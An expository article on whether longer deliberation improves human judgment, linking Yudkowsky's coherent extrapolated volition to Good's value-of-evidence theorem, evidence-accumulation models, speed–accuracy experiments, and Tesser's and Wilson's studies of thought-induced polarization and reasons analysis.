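# Diminishing and Negative Returns to Longer Deliberation in Human Judgment

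## What longer deliberation means and how better judgment is measured

Deliberation is conscious, effortful thinking about a question before answering it. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have examined the common assumption that more of it is better, at least when the stakes are high and there is no time pressure. Their results are mixed. On some tasks, people gain a lot from the first seconds of thought and almost nothing from later ones. In a few experiments, people who examined their own preferences carefully made worse choices than people who did not, though researchers still disagree about how widely such findings apply.

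Whether longer deliberation improves judgment matters to anyone who wants to act on what people would want if they thought much longer than they ever do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposed that a very powerful artificial intelligence should act on such wishes. It uses "extrapolated volition" for what a person would want under improved conditions, and "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) for the extrapolated wishes on which humanity agrees. The conditions are that people "knew more" and "thought faster", that they came closer to being who they would like to be, and that they "had grown up farther together".

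Yudkowsky explains the first two conditions with examples. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew more, he would ask for box B. The example for "thought faster" is someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After an extra week of thinking, the same person would see, and prefer, a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

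In the banana example, the person wants the banana both before and after the week of thinking, so the week changes only the plan, and the new plan is clearly simpler. Yudkowsky means the clause to cover goals as well as plans. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, expands "thought faster" to mean thinking as fast as the AI and considering all the arguments. Its example is a person who wants revenge on a rival family and gives up the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Here the extra thinking changes the goal itself, and it is much less obvious why the later wish is better. Yudkowsky has partial safeguards for such cases, including measures of how unpredictable, self-contradictory or hard to explain an extrapolated wish is. The proposal also assumes that people who think longer about a question tend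 to reach a better answer, and continue to do so as the extra thinking grows from seconds to weeks. Experiments can at least partly test this assumption.

### Subjective time and the returns to it

Thinking faster helps only because it makes room for more thinking. The relevant quantity is subjective time, the amount of thinking done as the thinker would experience it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, explains the idea with a hypothetical copy of a human mind running on a computer. If the copy runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, it does about 17 minutes of thinking in one second. At a million times the speed, it experiences a year every 31 seconds, and the extra week that produced the teddy-bear plan would take about 0.6 seconds.

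Subjective time differs from how fast time seems to pass. Someone on a stimulant may feel that an hour has gone by in ten minutes, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the drug probably doesn't change the speed of the brain's basic computations much. Clock time is therefore a fair measure of subjective time for an ordinary human brain, which lets psychologists study it with a stopwatch. But clock time is only an upper bound on deliberation, since someone who spends ten minutes at a desk may think about the question for only three.

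Yudkowsky also stipulates, arbitrarily by his own account, that "think faster" includes thinking *smarter*, for instance with more neurons. Experiments on unaltered people provide little evidence about the effects of thinking smarter in this sense, which can be very different from thinking faster. Bostrom and Yudkowsky quote the writer Vernor Vinge, who asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it would not, then past some point extra subjective time would not help the dog reach one.

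Economists call the benefit from an added unit of something its returns, and the term also applies to thinking time. The invented figures below show the percentage of questions that four groups answer correctly after 10 seconds, 1 minute and 10 minutes, with the change in percentage points for each added minute.

| Returns | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | Change per minute, first step | Change per minute, second step |
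|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 50 | 51 | 95 | +1.2 | +4.9 |
| Diminishing | 50 | 60 | 75 | +12 | +1.7 |
| Zero | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 50 | 45 | 36 | −6 | −1 |

Returns diminish when each added unit of thinking time improves judgment by less than the one before. In the row for diminishing returns, accuracy rises by 10 points and then by 15, but the later step is almost eleven times as long, so the gain per unit of time is smaller. Diminishing returns are still gains, and a thinker with unlimited time could keep collecting them. Returns are negative when added thinking time makes judgment worse, as when an exam candidate rereads a correct answer until she talks herself out of it. Returns can change within a single task. A person might gain quickly for a minute, gain nothing for the next five and then start to get worse.

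### Time given, time taken, and what to do with it

Experimenters study longer deliberation in several ways, and the results depend heavily on which one they use. They can set the time with a deadline or a compulsory wait (assigned time), or let people stop when they like and record how long each one took (chosen time). They can also tell people how to think without controlling the time, for example by asking for a written explanation.

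Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, used all of these methods in one experiment. They gave 3,667 adults living in the UK the same five puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5.

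People with no time constraint spent about 90 seconds on the five puzzles, or about 18 seconds each, and got 2.2 right on average. A five-second limit per puzzle lowered the average to about 1.5, even though only 30% of answers met the limit and the typical answer took 7 seconds. A compulsory 20-second wait raised the typical time to 28 seconds per puzzle, but the average score rose only to 2.3, a difference that chance easily explains. In an earlier experiment with 1,748 people, *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (2020), Isler and colleagues also found no sign that an imposed delay helped.

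Those three scores appear to rise up to about 18 seconds and then level off, but time may not be the only cause, because the groups also saw different prompts ("Be quick!" in one, a request to consider carefully in another). Ten extra seconds is also very little added deliberation, and Isler and Yilmaz suggest trying longer delays.

People told to rely on reason rather than emotion rated themselves much more reflective but scored no better. People who had to explain each answer in writing spent 389 seconds on the test, more than four times as long as people left alone, and got about 2.5 answers right. The group that gained the most averaged 3.2. They first worked through three practice problems, with feedback and an explanation of the bias behind each, and then summarized what they had learned. This training took several minutes, but they spent less time on the test itself than people who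 had to wait 20 seconds a puzzle (127 seconds against 139). Isler and Yilmaz note that the training may have worked so well because it and the test both consisted of reasoning problems.

An experiment that changes the instructions cannot show by itself what more time does, even if people also take longer. This matters especially for reasons analysis, which asks people to think about why they like or dislike something before they judge it. Worse judgments after reasons analysis are evidence of negative returns to longer deliberation only if people who deliberate longer without prompting also tend to analyze their reasons. They may, but this has to be shown separately.

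When people choose how long to think, they usually spend longer on questions they find hard, and they get those questions wrong more often. A researcher who merely compared quick answers with slow ones could conclude that thinking harms accuracy, even though difficulty caused both the slowness and the errors. Assigning the time at random prevents this mistake, but it makes people think for a period they would not have chosen.

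### Four yardsticks for a better judgment

How much longer deliberation helps also depends on how researchers measure improvement. They mostly use agreement with a known right answer or with experts, consistency across repeated choices, or later satisfaction. Only consistency and later satisfaction can be applied to questions about values without someone deciding the right answer in advance, and both are hard to apply to such questions.

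The clearest of these standards is a known right answer, such as 5 pence for the ball in the bat-and-ball problem. Some right answers follow from logic or arithmetic, while others depend on events, as with a weather forecast. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond called logical standards "coherence" criteria and factual standards "correspondence" criteria, as Dunwoody (2009) explains in *Introduction to the special issue*. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, argues that researchers have changed the meaning of both terms over the years and created confusion.

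Right answers can settle only the factual part of a dispute about values. Knowing where the diamond is can settle whether Fred should take box B, but not whether he ought to care about diamonds. A person who believes that moral questions have correct answers could in principle grade other people's moral judgments, but would first need to know those answers, which longer deliberation was meant to help find.

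When there is no right answer, researchers sometimes compare people's judgments with those of experts. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings, and 243 students' preferences among college courses with expert opinion, for which they used student evaluations of the courses. In the jam study, students who analyzed their reasons agreed less with the experts. But their preferences may not have been worse. The researchers raised this doubt themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), asking "what is the harm?" if the experts like one brand and we like another.

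The problem is worse with values, because someone must decide who the moral experts are. Experts chosen by profession disagree with one another, and choosing people for their good moral judgment requires already having a way to tell good moral judgment from bad.

Researchers can measure whether a person's judgments are consistent without an outside standard for which judgments are correct. They can offer the person the same choice twice, or look for circular preferences. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No single ranking can include all three preferences. The same check works on moral opinions, so having fewer circular preferences after longer deliberation could be evidence of better judgment.

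Consistency is a weak check, though. The pizza eater can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and checking for consistency doesn't show which one to reverse. A fanatic may also be perfectly consistent. If a person's hasty and considered answers differ, a simple test of repetition counts the change as a fault, although the extra thinking was meant to allow people to change their minds. A fairer test compares the answers a person gives after two separate long periods of thought.

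Later satisfaction is the measure closest to Yudkowsky's explanation of why handing Fred box A does not help him. Fred would be disappointed and wish he had chosen the other box. Wilson and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary preferences. They let 43 women at the University of Virginia choose a poster to take home, after half of them had written down why they liked or disliked each one. About 25 days later, a caller reached 40 of them and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and meant to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, would count something like later satisfaction as "pragmatism", which he defines as attaining one's goals and adds to Hammond's two classes of criteria.

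People can be asked how satisfied they are with any choice, including a choice of values, and regret is a natural sign that something went wrong. But the choice has also shaped the person reporting on it. Arbital mentions the possibility that people a thousand years from now might have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. They would presumably report no regrets. The same page describes a vegetarian who would most enjoy pepperoni. Serving it would score well on enjoyment but badly on what the vegetarian cares about. Some people would also complain whichever option they got, so their regret cannot be used to rank the options.

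### Reading the numbers

Studies of deliberation use different tests, so researchers compare their results using effect sizes, written d or g. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from their group's average. The g version includes a small correction for small samples. If one class averages 72 on an exam, another averages 70, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect size is 0.2. Most researchers call that small and treat 0.5 as medium. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, the 20-second wait had an effect of 0.02, written explanations 0.19 and the longer training 0.58, while the five-second limit lowered scores by 0.46. On their five-puzzle test, 0.19 amounts to about 0.3 of a puzzle.

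A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are usually the larger ones. If a study of 20 people finds an effect of 0.5 and a study of 200 finds 0.1, the combined figure, weighted by the number of people, is about 0.14, compared with a plain average of 0.3.

Pooling studies helps only if they are a fair sample of those that researchers ran. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when positive results are published more often than null results. If ten laboratories test a worthless memory trick, two might see an improvement by luck and publish it, while the other eight publish nothing. A meta-analysis of the published studies would then show that the trick works. One defence is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data, as Isler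 and Yilmaz did.

The Bayes factor matters most for claims that extra thinking does nothing. A statistically non-significant difference could easily have arisen by chance, but the study may also have been too small to detect a real effect. A Bayes factor divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. For example, suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and ten flips give five heads. A fair coin does that about 25% of the time and the weighted coin about 2.6% of the time, so the Bayes factor is roughly 9 in favour of the fair coin. A claim of zero returns to deliberation needs evidence of this kind, or a study large enough to rule out any gain worth having.

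## Why extra thought should help and where the gain should level off: models from the 1960s on

Some mathematics supports the assumption that more thinking tends to produce better answers. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an ideal reasoner can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. In the same decade, psychologists were building models of how people gather evidence for simple choices, in which accuracy rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Together, these ideas imply that extra thought helps by shrinking amounts and does harm only if something specific goes wrong.

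### Good's argument about free evidence

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A bettor who knows only that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse will reach one probability that Eclipse wins, and a bettor who also knows many other relevant facts will reach a different one. Each probability is correct given the bettor's information, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the better-informed one.

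Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's answer step by step. It concerns a reasoner who gives every possible state of the world a probability and every outcome a utility, a number for how much she wants it. She always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. If she chooses now, she gets

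max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

where the Hᵢ are the possible states and uᵢⱼ is the utility of option j in state i.

Now suppose she can first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. After each result she replaces her old probability for a state with her old probability for that state *given* the result, a rule that philosophers call conditionalization. Then she picks whichever option now looks best. Before she looks, the expected utility of this plan is

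Σₖ P(Eₖ) × max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ

The expected value of choosing after seeing the result can't be lower than the value of choosing now. The decision maker could always ignore the result and take the option that looked best at the start, which would give her what she gets by choosing now. Picking the best option for each result does at least as well. The gain is zero only if some option stays best whatever she observes.

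For example, suppose that exactly one of two answers is right, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A free signal points to the right answer 80% of the time. Four things can happen, with these probabilities:

| | Signal points to A | Signal points to B |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| B is right | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Without the signal, her best choice is A, which succeeds with probability 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. With it, she chooses whichever answer it points to and succeeds with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. A signal that is right only 55% of the time would be too weak to change her choice from A, so her chance of success would stay at 0.60.

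The guarantee covers only what she can expect beforehand. In 12% of cases A is right and the signal points to B, so she would have done better not to look. The guarantee also depends on her own view of the signal, which may be wrong. Suppose the signal is no better than a coin toss, but she believes it is 80% reliable. She follows it expecting to succeed 80% of the time, but succeeds only half the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50), ten percentage points less than if she had ignored it.

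Good was not the first to prove the result. Ramsey's note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), published sixty years after his death, contains a version of it. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage included a proof in his 1954 book on statistics. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that the reasoner is not certain of, such as a glimpse in bad light. The theorem fails for some reasoners who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In *Can free evidence be bad* (2016), Bradley and Steele discuss decision rules that permit such reasoners to turn down free evidence and rules that require them to, and they prefer those that only permit it.

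A theorem about evidence needs an extra step to apply to deliberation, because thinking does not bring in new observations from outside. Good supplied part of that step when he answered the objection that he had justified only gathering *new* evidence. A person's existing evidence, he replied, is like a written record, and consulting the record is also an observation. If this takes practically no time or effort, it is worth continuing until nothing is left in the record. This description fits remembering a relevant fact or noticing an overlooked consideration well, but it fits working out a logical consequence less well, because Good's ideal reasoner has already worked out all such consequences.

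The proof also covers only one's own choices. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth notes that the argument fails when one person decides whether another should learn more, a point Good made in 1974. Suppose a friend of the reasoner knows that A is right. Without the 80% signal, the reasoner would choose A. If she sees it, she will switch to B one time in five, so from the friend's point of view the signal lowers her chance of success from 1 to 0.8. An AI that extrapolates someone's wishes is also deciding how much another person should learn, so it can't simply rely on the theorem.

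### Adding up noisy samples

Good's theorem implies that extra evidence has value, but not how much or how quickly that value shrinks. Wartime work on statistical testing by Abraham Wald, Alan Turing and others partly answered these questions. For example, suppose each card in a shuffled deck carries the letter P or Q, one letter is on 60% of the cards, and the task is to find out which letter that is. Wald's method is to keep drawing until the evidence for one answer passes a fixed threshold, which here means until one letter is ahead by a set number of cards.

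Someone who stops at a lead of one takes a single card and is right 60% of the time. Waiting for a lead of five takes about 19 cards on average and gives 88% accuracy, while a lead of ten takes about 48 cards and gives 98%. So the first 18 extra cards add 28 percentage points of accuracy, and the next 29 add ten. In 1958 the psychologist Becker gave people a similar task, in which they could see as many cards as they wanted, and their behaviour roughly matched Wald's predictions.

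Two years later another psychologist, Stone, proposed that people make quick perceptual choices in the same way. In his model a person judging which of two lines is longer takes in a series of noisy impressions, adds them up, and answers when the total passes a threshold. A person who wants to be careful sets a higher threshold. The drift-diffusion model is the version in which the impressions arrive continuously instead of as separate samples. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues showed in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that no other procedure for choosing between two alternatives is more accurate at a given speed or faster at a given accuracy.

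The model has a simple formula for a person who must answer at a fixed time. Call the average strength of the evidence toward the right answer the drift, v, and the size of the random scatter in each sample the noise, s. After t samples the total has an average of v × t, but its scatter is only s × √t, because random errors partly cancel out. The person is right if the total favours the right answer, so

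accuracy = Φ(v√t / s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) about 98%. The square root is what makes returns diminish, since halving the effect of the noise takes four times as many samples.

Bogacz and colleagues also proved that there is always a best compromise between speed and accuracy for someone who wants the most right answers per hour. In the card example, if each card takes a second and there is a one-minute wait between decks, it's best to stop at a lead of four, which gives an accuracy of about 84%. If the wait is only ten seconds, it's best to look at one card and move on. In experiments, many people likewise answer more slowly and accurately when the pause between questions is longer. An extrapolated person who thinks a million times faster would lose almost no time by deliberating. But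 the formula also sets no limit on accuracy below 100%, which would mean that enough thought can settle any question on which the evidence leans even slightly the right way.

### What the deadline experiments found

Psychologists noticed the trade-off between speed and accuracy long before they had a model of it. In 1911 Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer, sorted their answers by how long they had taken, and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy. But people chose their own times, so the difficulty of the pairs could have distorted the relation. By the late 1960s researchers such as Pachella were setting deadlines, using a tone or message to signal when a response was too slow. Fitts (1966) used points instead, raising the penalty for errors in one condition and for slowness in another. Under both methods, people were more accurate when they took longer.

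Researchers disagreed about why accuracy rises with time. Ollman (1966) proposed that people do not accumulate evidence gradually. On each trial they either guess at random, which is fast, or process the picture fully, which is slow and accurate. On this account, longer deadlines raise average accuracy only because people guess less often, and time beyond what full processing requires does not improve accuracy. Yellott (1971) found good support for this idea in an easy colour task. Swensson (1972) then gave people a harder comparison of tilted rectangles and set aside the trials that looked like guesses, but accuracy on the rest still varied with time. Reed (1973) ruled out early guesses by letting people answer only when a picture disappeared, at a moment they could not predict, and accuracy still rose with time. Gradual accumulation has been the dominant explanation since then, though people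 do guess when a deadline is tight enough.

In a 1977 review, Wayne Wickelgren argued that researchers should measure the whole curve of accuracy against time, because a single average reflects both how hard the task is and how cautious people choose to be. Accuracy typically stays at chance for a short minimum time, rises steeply, then flattens out toward a limit. Researchers usually fit a curve in which accuracy closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to that limit in each equal interval. If chance is 50%, the limit is 90%, the minimum time is 300 milliseconds and half of the gap closes every 200 milliseconds, accuracy rises from 50% at 300 milliseconds to 70% at 500, 80% at 700 and 85% at 900.

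Heitz and Engle (2007) compared people with high and low working memory capacity, roughly the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Participants had to name the middle letter in a row such as HHSHH within deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups started at chance and levelled off at about the same accuracy. The high-capacity group reached that level sooner, but on this task more time was enough to make up for slower processing.

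In some tasks, extra time stops helping very quickly. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, a longer look improves accuracy only up to about 400 to 450 milliseconds. *Vision for the blind* fitted accumulation models to 20 people who did a similar task at their own pace, and found that the quality of the incoming evidence also stopped improving at about 400 milliseconds.

These decisions are about lines, letters and dots, and most take less than a second. The same curve may not describe an hour of thought about a job offer. Someone who thinks for an hour can find a new way to see the problem, like the plan with the teddy bear in Yudkowsky's banana example, and one such insight may help more than all the thinking before it. Accumulation models don't include such insights, so they may understate the benefit of long deliberation.

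### Why accuracy can stop short of 100%

The simple formula cannot produce a limit below 100%, but people's accuracy on memory tests often levels off well short of that. Ratcliff (1978) addressed this in a model of how people recognize items they have studied, by letting the drift vary from one question to the next. A person may remember one word strongly and another faintly, and for some words the memory may favor the wrong answer.

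Suppose, then, that each question carries a lasting tilt, a fixed push toward one answer or the other that affects every sample the person takes. The tilts scatter around zero with a typical size of η (the Greek letter eta). Accuracy becomes

accuracy = Φ(v / √(s²/t + η²))

More time shrinks s²/t toward zero but leaves η² unchanged, so accuracy cannot exceed Φ(v/η). The table compares a person with no tilt to one whose typical tilt is as large as the drift, with v = 0.2 and s = 1 for both.

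| Samples taken (t) | Accuracy with no tilt (η = 0) | Accuracy with tilt (η = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 25 | 84% | 76% |
| 100 | 98% | 81% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 83% |
| No limit | 100% | 84% |

With tilt, going from 1 sample to 25 adds about 18 points, the next 75 samples add five, and the 300 after that add two.

The 84% ceiling is an average over all questions. On about 16% of them, the tilt is strong enough to outweigh the drift, so the evidence leans toward the wrong answer. If it leans wrong by 0.2, the person answers correctly 42% of the time after one sample, 16% after 25 and 2% after 100. Extra thought therefore lowers accuracy on these questions while raising the person's overall score. The person may find it hard to tell these questions from the ones where more thought helps.

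A single accuracy score isn't enough to tell how much someone would gain from more time. Someone with the tilt in the table gets 76% right after 25 samples, and so does someone with no tilt but noisier samples (s = 1.41). After 100 samples, the first person gets 81% right and the second gets 92%.

There is good evidence that something like the tilt exists. Starns had people judge whether a screen held more or fewer than 50 asterisks, and varied how much the number changed from trial to trial. His model estimates of η were higher when the number varied more. Ratcliff and colleagues showed participants the same items twice, far apart, and found that people sometimes answered differently the second time, which suggests that part of the tilt comes from passing states such as attention. A person who returns to a question on another day may therefore start with a partly different tilt, which is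 one reason averaging their repeated guesses might help.

Researchers dispute how much of η is really tilt. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, tested this on recordings from 132 people who each spent 20 sessions judging whether they had seen words before. They added information about each trial to the model, including how common the word was, how long ago the person had studied it, and the person's brain activity. If η stood for real differences between trials, accounting for those differences should have shrunk it, as it did in their simulations. In the real data η hardly changed, even though for studied words the known differences amounted to 81% of the η that the standard model had estimated.

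Sun and colleagues accept that evidence varies from trial to trial, but they conclude that another process also makes slow answers worse and that the model's estimate of η includes its effect. One candidate is growing competition, in which each possible answer suppresses the other. A ceiling calculated from an estimated η is therefore uncertain, and if part of that estimate reflects a process that worsens with time, performance could fall instead of levelling off.

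### What has to go wrong before extra thought does harm

Under Good's assumptions, more thinking never lowers expected success, and with random tilts it lowers success only on some questions. Longer deliberation can make judgment worse overall only if sampling is biased, memory fails, goals shift or the person weighs the evidence incorrectly.

In laboratory tasks the samples appear on a screen, but someone thinking at a desk has to come up with her own. If those samples are biased in the same direction on most questions, their errors no longer average out. A man wondering whether he is a good driver may mostly remember the trips that went well, and if he thinks for another ten minutes he will remember more of them. The figures for a wrong-leaning question (42%, 16%, 2%) then apply to most of his questions instead of a minority. Biased samples do no harm, though, if the reasoner knows about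 the bias and corrects for it. A signal known to be wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one known to be right 80% of the time, because the reasoner can choose the opposite answer.

If old samples fade at a steady rate while equally good new ones arrive, accuracy still rises, then levels off at a lower ceiling than it would without forgetting. But accuracy can fall if the best evidence came early. The reasoner who saw the 80% signal and then forgot it returns to an accuracy of 0.60, and she may do worse if vaguer impressions have replaced it.

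The theorem also assumes that thinking doesn't change what the reasoner wants. Neth reasonably sets aside cases in which learning changes a person's utilities, since they leave no single scale for comparing the choices made before and after. The person in Arbital's example who talks himself out of revenge has done badly by his old goals but well by his new ones, and Good's theorem doesn't determine which goals should count.

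Weighing evidence correctly is probably the hardest condition to meet. A particularly easy mistake is to go over the same reason several times and count it as new evidence each time. Suppose the reasoner who leans 60 to 40 toward A gets a weak signal, right 55% of the time, that points to B. If she counts it once, she still favors A, and if she counts it twice, she still does, but only just. On the third pass she switches to B, although B's real chance is only 45%. If she treats every such signal this way, she follows all of them, and her success rate drops from 60% to 55%. The first two passes don't lower her accuracy, so a study that stopped there would find no harm.

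Neth shows that even the risk of weighing evidence badly can make it sensible to avoid evidence. Ann has to bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased, and she can watch the first toss for free. If it lands heads, she ought to put the chance of a second head at two in three. A bet that wins or loses $1 is then worth about 33 cents on average. But she might overreact, become more than 90% sure, and take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth minus $2 on average. (Neth puts her at exactly 90%, but the two bets look equally good to her at that point, so she has to be surer.) If Ann thinks she has more than a one in seven chance of overreacting, she does better on average by not watching and not betting.

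This holds even if she never makes the mistake, because Good's proof requires her to be *certain* that she will update correctly. Neth argues that anyone who knows the research on human reasoning errors has good reason not to be certain.

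## Thinking about one's reasons: experiments from 1975 to 1999 and their later tests

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists began to study what happens when people think about something for a few minutes without learning anything new. Abraham Tesser, at the University of Georgia, found that people's opinions grew more extreme. Timothy Wilson, at the University of Virginia, asked people to explain why they liked or disliked something, and found that they often changed their minds and sometimes made choices that looked worse. Wilson's studies are among the best-known evidence for negative returns to deliberation, but they were small, and a later test found no harm from giving reasons.

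### How thinking makes opinions more extreme

Sadler and Tesser (1973) gave each participant a likeable or dislikeable partner, then gave some participants time to think about him while others spent the same time on a distracting task. Those who had time to think ended up with stronger feelings about the partner, whether they liked him or not. Tesser and Conlee (1975) varied the thinking time itself, using political and social issues and news photographs. The longer people thought, from 30 seconds to three minutes, the more likely they were to move further in the direction they already leaned. The increase from 90 seconds to three minutes was larger than the one from 30 to 90 seconds, so there was no sign of the levelling off that psychologists see in tasks with lines and dots.

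Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, measured how attitudes shifted after 90 seconds of thought. The 64 students read four- or eight-adjective descriptions of fictitious people and rated each person from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). The experimenters then chose four people whom each student had moderately liked or disliked. The student reread each description, spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or filling in an unrelated questionnaire, and rated the person again.

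After students thought, 52% of their ratings had become more extreme, compared with 39% after the questionnaire. The whole difference came from the four-adjective descriptions. For those, ratings moved an average of about half a point further from neutral among students who thought, and about a third of a point back toward neutral among distracted students. With eight adjectives, ratings in both groups moved back toward neutral by the same small amount.

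Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that thinking adds new beliefs that fit the existing feeling. A student who reads that someone is honest might infer that he is also loyal, and like him more for it. A four-adjective description leaves more room for such additions. The evidence is indirect, because students who had thought about a person didn't list more thoughts about him afterwards, or more one-sided ones, than distracted students. Contrary to part of Tesser's theory, in *Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change*, people with more complex ways of thinking about others were no more likely to polarize after thinking. Brauer and colleagues (1995) also point to experiments in which people's attitudes grew more extreme merely from seeing the same thing repeatedly, so some of the effect may not require deliberate thought.

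Becoming more extreme is not always a mistake. If a reasoner is 60% confident in A over B and gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, the signal will point to A in 56% of cases. Even an ideal reasoner would therefore become surer of her first opinion more often than not. Her confidence in A rises to 86% when the signal points to A and falls to 27% when it points to B. Weighted by how often each happens, these average 60%, her starting confidence. An ideal reasoner can't expect further thinking to raise or lower her confidence on average, because if she did, she should already have changed it.

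The 52% figure doesn't show that the students reasoned badly. The average shift of half a point is more suspicious, although the comparison is loose because a liking score isn't a probability. The most likely error is counting the same adjective twice, as when a student infers loyalty from honesty and then treats loyalty as a second piece of evidence. This matters for very long deliberation because a person can keep drawing inferences from a first impression long after she has run out of facts. But nobody could say whether the students' final ratings were worse than their first ones, because the people they rated did not exist.

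### The jam and course studies

Wilson's experiments were better suited to that question, because they compared people's choices with some outside standard. Wilson and Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that covered the range of quality according to trained experts. Half of the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Finally everyone rated the jams. (A different experiment, with a jam display in a shop, concerns the number of options.)

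The psychologists Newell and Shanks discuss the results in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The correlation between the students' rankings and the experts' was 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 in the group that wrote reasons. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. With five jams, a student who swapped the experts' first and third choices would score 0.6, and one who put the experts' favourite last but otherwise agreed with them would score 0.

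In the course study, one group analyzed their reasons for liking or disliking the courses, and another rated how much each piece of information influenced them. Both groups agreed with the student evaluations less than a control group did. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, note that rating every attribute did more harm than analyzing reasons. The control students were also more likely to remember the important information and to preregister for highly rated courses.

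Wilson and Schooler proposed that rating every feature harms judgment by making the options look alike. Almost every course has some good and some bad features, and someone who rates them all gives too much attention to the ones that hardly matter. Suppose a student cares mostly about the teacher and the topic. Course A scores 9 and 8 out of 10 on these, and course B scores 3 and 4. On eight minor features, such as the room and the hour, both courses average 5. If the student weighs all ten features equally, the courses average 5.7 and 4.7, a much smaller gap than on the two features that matter most.

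If the student considers only what she cares about, the courses score 8.5 and 3.5. If she gives all ten features equal weight, they score 5.7 and 4.7. Course A's lead shrinks from five points to one, so a bad mood or a misremembered detail can now reverse the order. The extra information would do no harm if she gave each feature the right weight, but that is hard to do in one's head for ten features and several courses. People who skim may avoid the problem because they never get to the minor features.

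### The poster study

In a 1993 study, Wilson and colleagues judged choices by later satisfaction instead of expert opinion. They had women choose from five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the women first wrote about what they liked and disliked about the posters, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and chose one.

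| | Control group | Reasons group |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking of the two paintings (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average liking of the three humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Share who took home a painting | 95% (20 of 21) | 64% (14 of 22) |
| Satisfaction about 25 days later (standard units) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The standard units put the answers to all the follow-up questions on one scale, where 0 is the average for everyone in the study. At the follow-up, the women who had written reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the control group. If writing reasons made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. On the day of the experiment, the women who wrote reasons had liked the posters they chose at least as much as the control group liked theirs.

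### How putting reasons into words could change a preference

Wilson and colleagues think that people often don't know exactly why they like something, although the liking itself usually serves them well. When asked to explain it, they give whatever reasons come to mind easily and sound plausible, then adopt the attitude those reasons imply. A person who enjoys a Monet painting of a haystack may find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that haystacks are dull, and so come to like the painting less. In effect, she gives more weight to the features she can describe and less to those that actually moved her.

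The poster study has some direct evidence for this. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster). For the paintings the numbers were closer (1.59 against 1.20), even though the control group greatly preferred the paintings. An assistant judged from the written reasons alone how much each woman seemed to like each poster, and these judgments correlated at 0.93 with the women's own ratings.

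According to the last part of the explanation, once a woman has hung the cat poster at home, her reasons fade, she goes back to judging pictures as she usually does, and she finds that she doesn't much like the poster. Similarly, Wilson and colleagues had found in earlier studies that the attitudes people expressed right after analyzing their reasons poorly predicted what they did later.

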